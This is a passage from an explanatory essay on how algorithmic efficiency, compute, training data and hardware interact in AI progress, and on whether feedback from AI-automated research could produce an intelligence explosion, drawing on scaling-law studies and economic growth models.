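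The same problem affects yearly rates. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers whose efficiency grows 63% a year only when measured against LSTMs, and almost all of that gain comes from the growth in compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the fitted exponents give yearly efficiency growth of 59% for the Retro transformer and 73% for the modern one, even without any new inventions. Efficiency also appears to grow when measured against a transformer that follows Kaplan's allocation, because that older allocation gets worse with scale.

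Effective compute for this series grows 4.1-fold per year measured against ordinary transformers and 6.7-fold per year measured against LSTMs. Over five years, the total growth implied by the two rates differs by about one order of magnitude for the same models. A forecaster can use either rate, as long as they use the same reference when converting effective compute into performance.

The flat trend against ordinary transformers assumes a constant 2-fold gain, which Gundlach and colleagues took from published comparisons. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an essay by J. Tillman for the research organisation Forethought, cites two later studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but if either study is right that the gain grows with compute,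 efficiency has been growing against ordinary transformers too.

### How far the finding can be trusted

Small inaccuracies in the exponents have large effects when the curves are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the transformer's exponent and the LSTM's by 25%, while keeping the curves in place at 10^16 FLOP, where they have measurements. Their estimate of the total gain for 2023, originally 3,360-fold, then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, almost two orders of magnitude. Changing the exponent without adjusting the coefficient k gave a range of 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but this overstates the uncertainty because it also moves the curve away from the errors they had measured.

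The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, much less than the 25% test allows for. The larger risk is that a better-tuned LSTM would have a different slope. Researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Moving the floor between 1.6 and 2.2 changes the total much less than changing the exponent does.

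Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, objects mainly to projecting results from tiny models over five orders of magnitude, which he calls "heroic". He points out that the scale-dependence could change at larger scales, with the curves running parallel beyond some point or diverging faster. He would like to see the same experiment at larger scale, with better data and post-training included.

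In a larger experiment, *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared a transformer of the Llama 2 design with xLSTM, a modern redesign of the LSTM. The study trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The fitted exponents were nearly identical, at 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM when both saw 22 tokens per parameter. The difference was even smaller with more tokens per parameter. By the same derivation, these exponents imply that the relative efficiency of the two networks changes by only 5% to 16% for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with a doubling in the LSTM experiment.

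Beck and colleagues didn't subtract a floor from the error, so their slopes of 0.050 and 0.047 can't be compared directly with 0.089 and 0.067. The ratio of their two slopes is a fairer comparison, because subtracting a floor would steepen both lines by a similar proportion when the errors are close.

The xLSTM also reached a lower error than the transformer for the same compute over the whole range. Part of this advantage comes from the experiment's longer texts, which were 8,192 tokens, compared with 128 in Gundlach and colleagues' work. The compute needed for a transformer's attention calculation grows with the square of the text's length, while the xLSTM's compute grows in proportion to the length. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that hosts the project's code, and so may have an interest in the outcome.

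This result doesn't refute the historical claim, because Gundlach and colleagues meant to represent the methods of 2012 and so left out xLSTM. It does suggest that reading text one word at a time isn't what made the old LSTM scale badly. Gundlach and colleagues cite two studies that found little change in exponents across network designs or optimizers, but also one on speech recognition that found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs. A difference in exponents between major designs seems possible but uncommon, and nobody has measured the LSTM's exponent at close to modern scale.

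Smaller improvements show no consistent pattern. The speedrun records, for instance, brought similar gains on both tracks, slightly larger on the one with the smaller model. Sanderson and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the computation in attention in their 50-million- and 110-million-parameter models. Sparse attention, which links each word to only some of the earlier ones, had a compute-equivalent gain of 0.52 in the smaller model, meaning it nearly doubled the compute needed, and 0.96 in the larger one. Multi-query attention, which shares some parameters between parts of the calculation, had a gain of 0.67 in the smaller model and 0.93 in the larger one.

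Sanderson and colleagues take a gain that grows with model size as the sign of a method that helps at scale. Two methods showed this growth, though neither gain exceeded 1. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile, because both methods finished with a lower error than the plain model at the larger size, which should mean a gain above 1. The gains from layer normalisation and rotary encoding shrank as the model grew.

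Gains can also disappear at scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helps when compute is scarce but helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale, according to Anson Ho at Epoch AI. In the formula, these are negative interactions between compute and algorithms. They don't show up in the history of famous methods because developers stop using techniques that fail at scale.

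### If compute growth slows

If much of the measured progress in algorithms comes from applying a few old changes at larger scale, that progress should slow when compute growth does. Studies that relate efficiency to a model's date can't detect this, because compute has risen so steadily that its effect is hard to separate from that of time. Under the Retro transformer's formula, a fall in compute growth from 4.1-fold to 2-fold a year would reduce annual growth in efficiency, measured against the LSTM, from 59% to 26%, even if researchers went on working exactly as before.

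At a fixed 10^18 FLOP, the same formula combined with the 2.6-fold gain from other methods gives about 160-fold progress between 2012 and 2023, instead of 3,360-fold. The doubling time for efficiency lengthens from about 11 months to 18. In a similar comparison, Forethought uses larger totals, apparently from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, and finds that the doubling time lengthens from about 7 months to 13. In both versions, most of the gain at fixed compute comes from the switch to the transformer. For very small runs of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put algorithmic progress at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years.

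They expect limits on compute to slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. A method that looks only slightly better, or even worse, in small experiments may be far better at scale, and researchers without large clusters can't find out. Forethought adds that scale makes good methods easier to recognise. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM, perhaps by 100-fold instead of the 1,000-fold of a well-built one, so its advantage would be hard to miss.

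Some policy proposals would cap the largest training runs, and one that Forethought discusses sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP. Its supporters worry that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, so that in five years a run at the cap would match one 243 times larger today. They therefore also want to restrict research on algorithms. If most past gains needed growing compute, the cap would stay effective for longer and the research restrictions would matter less. A plan that lets training runs grow while restricting research on algorithms would be harder to enforce, because each increase in scale would make the next method more obvious.

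Sanderson and colleagues put more weight on the gains that don't need scale, such as the combined 3.5-fold gain in their smaller model, and conclude that freezing compute would not stop progress. They also point to DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. But one of DeepSeek's main methods was mixture of experts, which Sanderson and colleagues class as dependent on compute, with its largest benefits above 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek's saving came in a very large run, so it doesn't show what researchers could achieve with small ones.

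The past may also be an unreliable guide to a world in which compute has stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates a stall with its extreme model, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T. If T stays at 100 while A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. After that, no improvement in A helps until T grows. But the paper also suggests that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to grow. They had little reason to look for methods for making the most of a fixed budget, and might start looking if compute were frozen. Forethought adds that if each new scale opens up a different set of possible methods, past rates are a poor guide to how many remain to be found at the next one.

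Anson Ho thinks a compute bottleneck is likely but not absolute. Existing forecasts of how fast better software could improve AI attribute past gains to research effort, and sometimes to the compute used for experiments, but they leave out the growth of training runs. He argues in Epoch AI's newsletter that they may therefore greatly overstate what research alone can achieve. Researchers could still get around the bottleneck by finding methods with much steeper scaling, or many small improvements that work at any scale. He suspects both are hard, since otherwise someone would probably have found them by now. The bottleneck may also be weaker for gains from better data, including the practice tasks developers now use to train models by trial and error.

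## Inputs that hold one another back

A shortage of one input can limit what another can do, as when a better algorithm needs more compute to help. Economists call two inputs complementary if more of one raises the value of adding more of the other. A delivery firm with ten vans and ten drivers gains almost nothing from ten more vans or ten more drivers alone, but with both it can double its deliveries.

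Two extreme cases show how much inputs can hold one another back. If output is the product of two inputs, X × Y, raising X tenfold raises output tenfold, however much Y there is. Raising both tenfold raises output 100-fold, which is the product of the separate gains, so the interaction is zero. If output is the smaller of the two, min(X, Y), and they start out equal, raising either one alone tenfold changes nothing, while raising both tenfold raises output tenfold. The product of the separate gains is 1, so the interaction is an order of magnitude. The formula for effective compute assumes a pure product. Real training lies somewhere in between, and for model size and training text we can calculate where.

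### Model size and training text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the prediction errors with the two-term law that Ho and colleagues later built on:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

As before, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text (here in tokens) and the first number is the floor. The middle term is the error that a model of N parameters would make even after perfect training. The last term is the error due to limited training text. Increasing either N or D reduces only the term that contains it and leaves the other unchanged.

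A model the size of Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and is trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its parameter term is 0.083 and its data term is 0.163, so the removable error is 0.247.

The compute equivalent of an error is the amount of compute a balanced run would need to reach it. A balanced run divides its compute between parameters and text in the way that minimizes error. Its removable error is proportional to compute to the power −0.154, where 0.154 is 0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28), so the compute needed to reach a given removable error is proportional to that error to the power −6.51. Halving the removable error is therefore equivalent to using about 90 times as much compute.

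| Run | Parameter term | Data term | Removable error | Gain in balanced compute | Actual compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1× | 1× |
| Ten times the parameters | 0.038 | 0.163 | 0.201 | 3.8× | 10× |
| Ten times the text | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.169 | 11.7× | 10× |
| Both | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 89× | 100× |

The gains from scaling the model and the text separately multiply to 44, about half of the 89-fold gain from scaling both together, so the interaction is +0.31 OOM. Enlarging only the model gains little because the data term stays at 0.163, which is then 81% of the removable error. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would be worth only about 15 times the compute. Once the text has grown tenfold, the same increase in parameters gives a 7.6-fold gain instead of 3.8-fold. The interaction depends on the size of the increase, and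 is just +0.03 OOM if both inputs only double.

The 89-fold gain takes 100 times the training compute, though, because compute is proportional to N × D. A balanced run with that much compute would reach about 120 times the starting model, more than 100 because the starting model is itself out of balance. Under the scaling law, the best split of the starting model's compute is 33 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, and a balanced run could match that model with 84% of the compute. Extra text corrects most of the imbalance, so using ten times the text, and therefore ten times the compute, gives slightly more than a tenfold gain. The joint gain is twice the product of the separate gains because increasing both inputs relieves a shortage, part of which appears only because each separate increase leaves the other input unchanged.

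The exact figures depend on the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and found that the published law fitted them badly. The paper had rounded its constants, and the fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The published constants imply that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter (the rounded ones used above imply over 90 at this scale). The refitted law, L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366, implies about 20, which is Chinchilla's own ratio. Under the refit, then, the starting model is not short of text at all. The interaction survives the change:

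| Each input raised tenfold | Parameters alone | Text alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure product | 10× | 10× | 100× | 0 |
| Published law, from Chinchilla's size | 3.8× | 11.7× | 89× | +0.31 OOM |
| Refitted law, from Chinchilla's size | 6.6× | 6.0× | 100× | +0.40 OOM |
| Strict minimum, from a balanced start | 1× | 1× | 100× | +2 OOM |

All of these gains are measured in balanced compute, so 100 in the last column of gains means only that the run used its compute well. By this measure, parameters and text are about a fifth of the way from a pure product to a strict minimum.

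When one input is severely short, training probably comes closer to being limited by that input alone. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter out of their fit. The errors of these runs were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute, and the two-term law doesn't describe them well. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives an extended law for cases where unique text is limited, in which repeated tokens and surplus parameters both add less and less.

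Large developers once trained models on far too little text for their size. GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter and Google's PaLM on 1.44, according to Ho and colleagues, and DeepMind's Gopher on about one. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and beat it by over 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer and stored its parameters more precisely, so the comparison isn't entirely clean. But in a more controlled test at 10^21 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues again found that a smaller model trained on more text did better.

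Some developers now deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because such models are cheaper to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest error from a fixed training budget.

The interaction matters most when the two gains come from different parts of the formula. Suppose a lab has used up its 1.4 trillion tokens and can't usefully repeat them. If its budget grows tenfold, it can only build a bigger model, which gives a 3.8-fold gain. If it finds a new supply of text but has no extra money, it can rebalance its run for a 1.2-fold gain. With both, it gains 12-fold, while multiplying the separate gains gives only 4.5-fold. The interaction is +0.43 OOM, or about five months of progress at the trend rate of 1.06 OOM a year. With the refitted constants it is +0.18 OOM.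 An outside observer would be surprised by the combined gain, although the lab has only recovered what it was losing to its shortage of text.

### Chips, memory and networks

Hardware comes closer to a strict minimum. A chip can't work on numbers that haven't reached it, whether from its own memory or from other chips. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chip can do 10^15 operations per second, its connections deliver 10^12 numbers per second, and the work needs one new number for every 500 operations. The connections then limit the chip to 5 × 10^14 operations per second, half its peak. Doubling the chip's peak speed alone doesn't help. Making the connections four times as fast only doubles the actual speed, because the chip then reaches its peak. Doing both quadruples the actual speed, so the interaction is +0.30 OOM.

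When the connections between chips limit performance, an analyst who calculates hardware price-performance from peak chip speeds would overstate the gain from a faster chip and miss the gain from a faster network.

Connections between chips become a tighter limit as more chips share the same work. Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the steps in each multiplication can be pictured as a three-dimensional block. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that chips move the least data when each gets a cube-shaped piece of the block. A chip's arithmetic is then proportional to the volume of its cube, and the data it moves is proportional to the surface area. If eight times as many chips share the block, each cube's edges halve. Each chip then does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves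 a quarter as much data, so it moves twice as much data per operation.

Adding chips to a training run helps only up to a point. Developers can divide a run among chips by splitting up the examples in each batch, the tables inside a layer, the layers themselves, or the separate experts in a mixture-of-experts model. But each layer still has to wait for the one before it, and each batch has to wait for the corrections from the last one. Using more chips on bigger batches gets around the second wait until extra examples add little to each correction.

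Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put these limits into a model of a three-month training run. With 2024 chips and networks, utilisation starts to fall noticeably above about 10^28 FLOP. That was a hundred times the largest run at the time, and about three years away if compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year. Specialised networks already on sale would raise that threshold to about 10^30 FLOP. Beyond about 10^31 FLOP, no run could finish in three months even at low utilisation, because signals between chips take too long. Better networks might add at most two orders of magnitude, and after that developers would need methods that work with much bigger batches or with wider, shallower models.

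These are theoretical estimates, since nobody can test a run with millions of chips. The model leaves out some of the overhead of moving data, so the real limits could arrive earlier. A very different kind of network could also change the limits. A fall in utilisation lowers H in the formula, so a lab that raised its budget tenfold past such a limit would get less than ten times the operations.

### Methods that make larger runs possible

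Money and parallel computing are complementary too. Hernandez and Brown point out that when a researcher has a fixed amount of time, the number of chips in a run is limited both by how many they can pay for and by how many can usefully work on one problem. The smaller number sets the size of the run.

Suppose a lab's current methods can use at most 1,000 chips to train one model, and a new method raises this to 10,000. If the lab can only afford 1,000 chips, the new method doesn't increase its compute. If it can afford 10,000 chips but has only the old method, the extra 9,000 sit idle. With both, its compute rises tenfold in the same time, an interaction of one order of magnitude (OOM). The lab could also triple its compute without the new method by running 1,000 chips for nine months instead of three, which would cut the interaction to +0.52 OOM.

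The new method wouldn't appear in any standard measurement of algorithmic efficiency, because it performs the same additions and multiplications as the old one and only spreads them over more machines. On a run that both can handle, they need the same number of FLOP to reach the same score, so the compute-equivalent gain is exactly 1. If only the new method can handle the run, there is no old score to compare with. Fixed-size tests miss these gains. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, everyone uses the same eight chips, so a better way to coordinate 100,000 chips can't set a record.

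The gain from a better parallel method appears as a larger training run, so it counts towards S rather than A. This is why Hernandez and Brown's 37,500-fold remainder covers bigger budgets and better parallel methods together. Their efficiency figures also leave out better chip utilisation and low-precision arithmetic. If a parallel method makes a tenfold larger run possible, multiplying A by ten as well as including the tenfold rise in actual compute would count the same gain twice.

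### Whether data will run short

Text is the input people worry about most. Training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens already took 1.24 passes through its main web collection and 3.4 through Wikipedia. Ten times as many tokens from the same sources would have required about twelve passes through the web collection, but the two-term law assumes new text.

If the amount of training text stops growing and nothing else changes, the law predicts a sharp slowdown. Starting from Chinchilla's size, the first tenfold increase in parameters is equivalent to a 3.8-fold increase in balanced compute, the second to a 2.0-fold increase and the third to a 1.4-fold increase. Each takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

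Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) argues that limits on data will slow AI progress without stopping it. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI systems do the research on AI software and progress accelerates, even though compute grows slowly. Forethought distinguishes the quantity, quality and coverage of data, where coverage means whether the data includes a given skill at all. It accepts that limited quantity and quality already reduce what developers gain from larger pre-training runs. But it expects quantity to matter little during an explosion, because better software lets developers reach the same ability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

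Forethought takes data quality and coverage more seriously. Developers have so far improved their data mostly by filtering out poor text and paying skilled people for good examples. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Once AI systems are better than the best experts, they will have nobody left to copy and must produce better examples themselves, which takes compute. Coverage would suffer because current models learned today's methods from millions of human-written posts and programs, and no such library would exist for methods that AI invents. Forethought would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the length of the explosion. It worries more about algorithms that need more and more compute, which it says could plausibly block an explosion, but it counts that as a shortage of compute.

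Critics doubt that automating AI research would lead to systems that are good at most jobs. They argue that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. More efficient learning wouldn't solve this, they argue, because a system that learns from a tenth as many examples still needs some. On this view, AI would have to work in hospitals, factories and offices for a long time before it could learn what happens there.

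Forethought replies that the data could come quickly. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, four months would yield about 300 years of experience per occupation. Companies might refuse to share what makes them special, but an AI developer could pay them more than they expect to earn from it, or train a system that only they can use. Forethought also argues that a method of learning transfers well to new tasks, even though a trained network transfers poorly. AlphaZero's method mastered both chess and Go, though a network trained on one can't play the other. This reply is good for jobs that people already do on screens, but weaker for work where mistakes have serious consequences and results take years to appear, because recording more of the work doesn't make the results arrive sooner.

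Much of the disagreement is about the extent to which better learning methods can replace data. In the two-term law, a method that made every token as useful as ten would shrink the data term as much as ten times the text would. At Chinchilla's size, this would raise effective compute 11.7-fold with no extra compute. If the lab also made the model ten times larger, the total gain would be 89-fold for ten times the compute. Forethought's case depends on such methods continuing to appear, and Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how much more efficiently language models now learn from data than they used to. Published estimates differ too widely to settle this. At the 2.5-fold a year in Ho and colleagues' fit, making text go ten times as far would take two and a half years, but at the 1.1-fold left after Whitfill's full correction, it would take 24.

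## Gains that speed up later gains

Some gains raise effective compute once, as when a lab that is short of text finds a new supply. Others also change how fast effective compute grows afterwards. For example, a cheaper training method might attract investors who pay for more chips, or produce an AI system that helps find the next method. This is feedback, or compounding in the strict sense. E = H × S × A still holds at every moment, and the logarithms still add, but S and A now grow at rates that depend on earlier gains. Two improvements that only multiply on the day a lab adopts them can therefore raise its effective compute by far more than their product a few years later.

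Researchers mostly discuss three feedback loops. Cheaper effective compute can attract more spending, more compute allows more experiments, and AI systems can do some of the research.

### Spending that follows efficiency

When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, many commentators expected AI labs to buy fewer chips. Satya Nadella responded by citing the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. Epoch AI agreed that spending would probably rise but disagreed with the analogy. Most energy studies find that efficiency still reduces consumption. More efficient water use has often increased water consumption, while better fuel economy in cars mostly just saves money.

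Epoch AI argues that whether a gain in A also raises S depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods, σ, which measures how strongly buyers switch to AI when it gets cheaper. If σ is above 1, a fall in AI's price raises its share of their spending. In the usual formula, a k-fold fall in the price of AI changes spending on it, relative to other goods, by a factor of k^(σ−1). Suppose better methods make AI ten times cheaper. With σ at 1.5, relative spending rises 3.2-fold and buyers get 32 times as much AI, so the gain in A has also raised S. With σ at 0.5, relative spending falls to about a third and buyers get only 3.2 times as much.

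The history of computing fits both cases. Between 1945 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillion-fold. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, which implies a σ above 1. After the dot-com crash the share fell, and it is now about 0.6%. Epoch AI suggests that consumer markets became saturated, since a second phone adds little for someone who can use only one at a time.

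In the deep-learning era, spending on AI compute has grown more than a thousandfold while better algorithms made training cheaper, so efficiency gains don't always reduce spending. This doesn't show that efficiency caused the rise, because investors may have been paying for the benefits of scale and might have done so even with worse algorithms.

A method that still helps in the largest training runs makes those runs more worthwhile, so it gives labs a reason to spend more, while distillation does not. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek-V3's main methods to help at that scale.

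If AI stalled at roughly the level of chatbots, its market would eventually fill up like the market for phones. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this by replacing human work. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, so AI that could do any job might raise the share of GDP spent on computing about 100-fold. That increase is an upper limit, could happen only once, and depends on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

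Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect the spending loop to be slower than the research loops. Labs get most of their money from investors rather than customers, so better AI raises budgets mainly by raising investors' expectations. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. Labs may also be slow to turn money into chips. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

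### The growth model

Economists describe the other two loops with a model they also use for innovation in general:

growth rate of A = c × R^p / A^b

R is research input, everything that goes into finding better methods, and c is a constant. The exponent p measures how much extra research speeds up progress. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. With p at 0.5 and b at 1, doubling research input makes A grow 41% faster, while doubling A halves A's growth rate.

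The ratio r = p/b determines how much a lasting increase in research input eventually raises A. If research input rises k-fold and stays there, A grows faster than it otherwise would until the added difficulty of finding ideas cancels the effect of the extra input. This happens when A is x times as high as it would otherwise have been, where k^p = x^b, so x = k^r. With r = 0.5, ten times the research input eventually makes A 3.2 times as high.

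To get feedback, suppose that AI systems do the research and that R rises in proportion to A × C, where C is the lab's compute. Better methods then supply more research. If the lab gets a permanent k-fold increase in C, the first round raises R by k and A by k^r. The higher A raises R by another k^r, which raises A by k^(r²), and so on. The total gain in effective compute is

k × k^r × k^(r²) × … = k^(1 + r + r² + …) = k^(1/(1−r))

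as long as r is below 1. For a tenfold gain with r at 0.5, the rounds are 10, 3.2, 1.8, 1.3 and so on, and they multiply to 100. In logarithms, the lab gains one order of magnitude from the compute and eventually another from feedback.

The second order of magnitude takes years to arrive. The table assumes A would otherwise grow a steady 2.8-fold a year and compares the lab with one that never got the extra compute. The two columns have the same r but different exponents.

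| Years after a tenfold gain in compute | Gain in E with p = 0.5, b = 1 | Gain in E with p = 0.25, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10× | 10× |
| 1 | 35× | 19× |
| 2 | 57× | 30× |
| 5 | 90× | 60× |
| 10 | 99× | 87× |

If r is below 1, the lab keeps its lead after a single gain, but its growth rate gradually falls back to the old one.

When r is above 1, each round is larger than the last and the sum has no limit. A then grows faster and faster even if C never rises again. Suppose the first doubling of A takes 8 months, with C fixed. If p is 0.8 and b is 1, so that r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take over 13 years. If r is exactly 1, ten doublings take 6.7 years. If p is 1 and b is 0.8, so that r is 1.25, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and ten take just under four years. The formula then implies infinitely many more doublings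 within the next 16 months, so it must break down before then.

### Whether AI researchers need more experiments

Setting R equal to A × C is a big simplification. It assumes that AI has completely replaced human researchers, and that methods that reduce the compute needed for training also reduce the compute needed to run finished systems by the same factor. It also treats quantity as a substitute for quality. Karthik Tadepalli points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

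The most disputed omission is experiments. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If a new method must be tested at close to full scale, the number of useful experiments is the lab's research compute divided by the compute of a frontier run. Better methods raise the effective compute of both by the same factor, so A cancels out. Adding AI researchers would then produce more ideas without allowing more of them to be tested.

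Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether research labour can replace compute. They collected data on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so they could see how far the firms shifted from researchers to compute. They again summarised the response as an elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, scarce compute eventually stops progress from speeding up.

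Whitfill and Wu's simpler model, which counts research compute in raw operations, gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Their second model, which counts near-frontier experiments instead, gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. The two models therefore support opposite conclusions from the same 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu note that adding the size of training runs to the simpler model changed its answer, which shouldn't have happened if that model were right. But they had better data for the simpler model.

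Research compute is the weakest number in both models. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The 90% estimate for the same company and year implies nine times as much for research as for training, though the two figures may rest on different definitions of research. A wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second model could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

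Whitfill and Wu also derive when progress would explode once AI can do everything a researcher does. With an elasticity above 1, it explodes if r is above 1, as in the basic model. With an elasticity of exactly 1, r times the weight of labour in research must exceed 1, so r must be above 2 if labour and compute have equal weight. With an elasticity below 1, progress explodes only if ideas get easier to find as A rises. In that case a fixed team of humans would also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

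An elasticity (σ) below 1 can still allow a large speed-up before progress reaches its ceiling. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses 0.83 and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Giving labour and compute equal weight reproduces this figure, since the ceiling is then 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The ceiling falls to about 3 at an elasticity of 0.61 and to 2 at 0.5. Davidson quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how complementary the inputs are, so the size of the ceiling is mostly a guess.

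Josephson, whose team ran Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, argues that scale-dependent methods may also take the most compute to find and validate. Critics reply that researchers first found the transformer in runs of around 10^19 FLOP, tiny by today's standards. They focus on whether careful small experiments can predict large ones. If a lab can trust experiments a thousandth the size of its frontier run, it can do a thousand times as many with the same compute as it could at full scale. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. The advantage would have to keep growing, which could happen if AI systems became steadily better than people at extrapolating from small runs.

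### Estimates of r

In the model, if A and research input both grow at steady rates, r equals the ratio of the two growth rates, so researchers can estimate it from historical data. Tadepalli compares his estimate with those by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Erdil and colleagues, and by Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
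| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image classifiers | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image classifiers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so we can't tell from history which side of the threshold we are on. Even below the threshold, the result is very sensitive to r. A tenfold gain in compute would become a 134-fold gain in effective compute if r is 0.53, the bottom of the chess range, and about a 760,000-fold gain if r is 0.83, the central estimate. The larger gain would take so long to arrive that we shouldn't expect the constants to hold until then. Ho and Whitfill describe the data and assumptions behind this debate as shakier than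 most people realise, and want experiments instead.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

These estimates describe what would happen if AI did all the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work, but that no system can yet design its successor alone. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

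Lines of code are a poor measure of research, so Anthropic has also tried to measure automation directly. It sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and had its own models rate how far AI had taken over each. According to its September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic published only the totals.

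Even if Claude did that 26% entirely alone, research might not go much faster. Tadepalli's model treats research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the tasks left to people limit total output. If AI does a share α of the tasks, research output can rise by at most a factor of (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), however much compute the AI systems have. σ measures how well one task substitutes for another, and Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from an economic model by Epoch AI. The limit rises steeply with α, from 2.2-fold at 26% to about 6-fold at 50% and 370-fold at 90%.

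Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's current strength by multiplying the strengths of its links. They take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They also find that ten times the effective compute raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index by about 15 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 15 points increase research effort tenfold, or by roughly 15% with each point.

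The actual figure seems lower. In early 2025, studies found no clear gain from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff later reported that its models made them four times as productive, after the index had risen by about 16 points. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be strengthening.

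A loop below the threshold can still add a lot. The fourfold gain is 0.60 OOM over 16 points, or 0.56 OOM for each tenfold rise in effective compute. When r is 1, this 0.56 replaces r in the feedback formula. The table shows the results for the Anthropic figure and for both ends of the range in a 2026 survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

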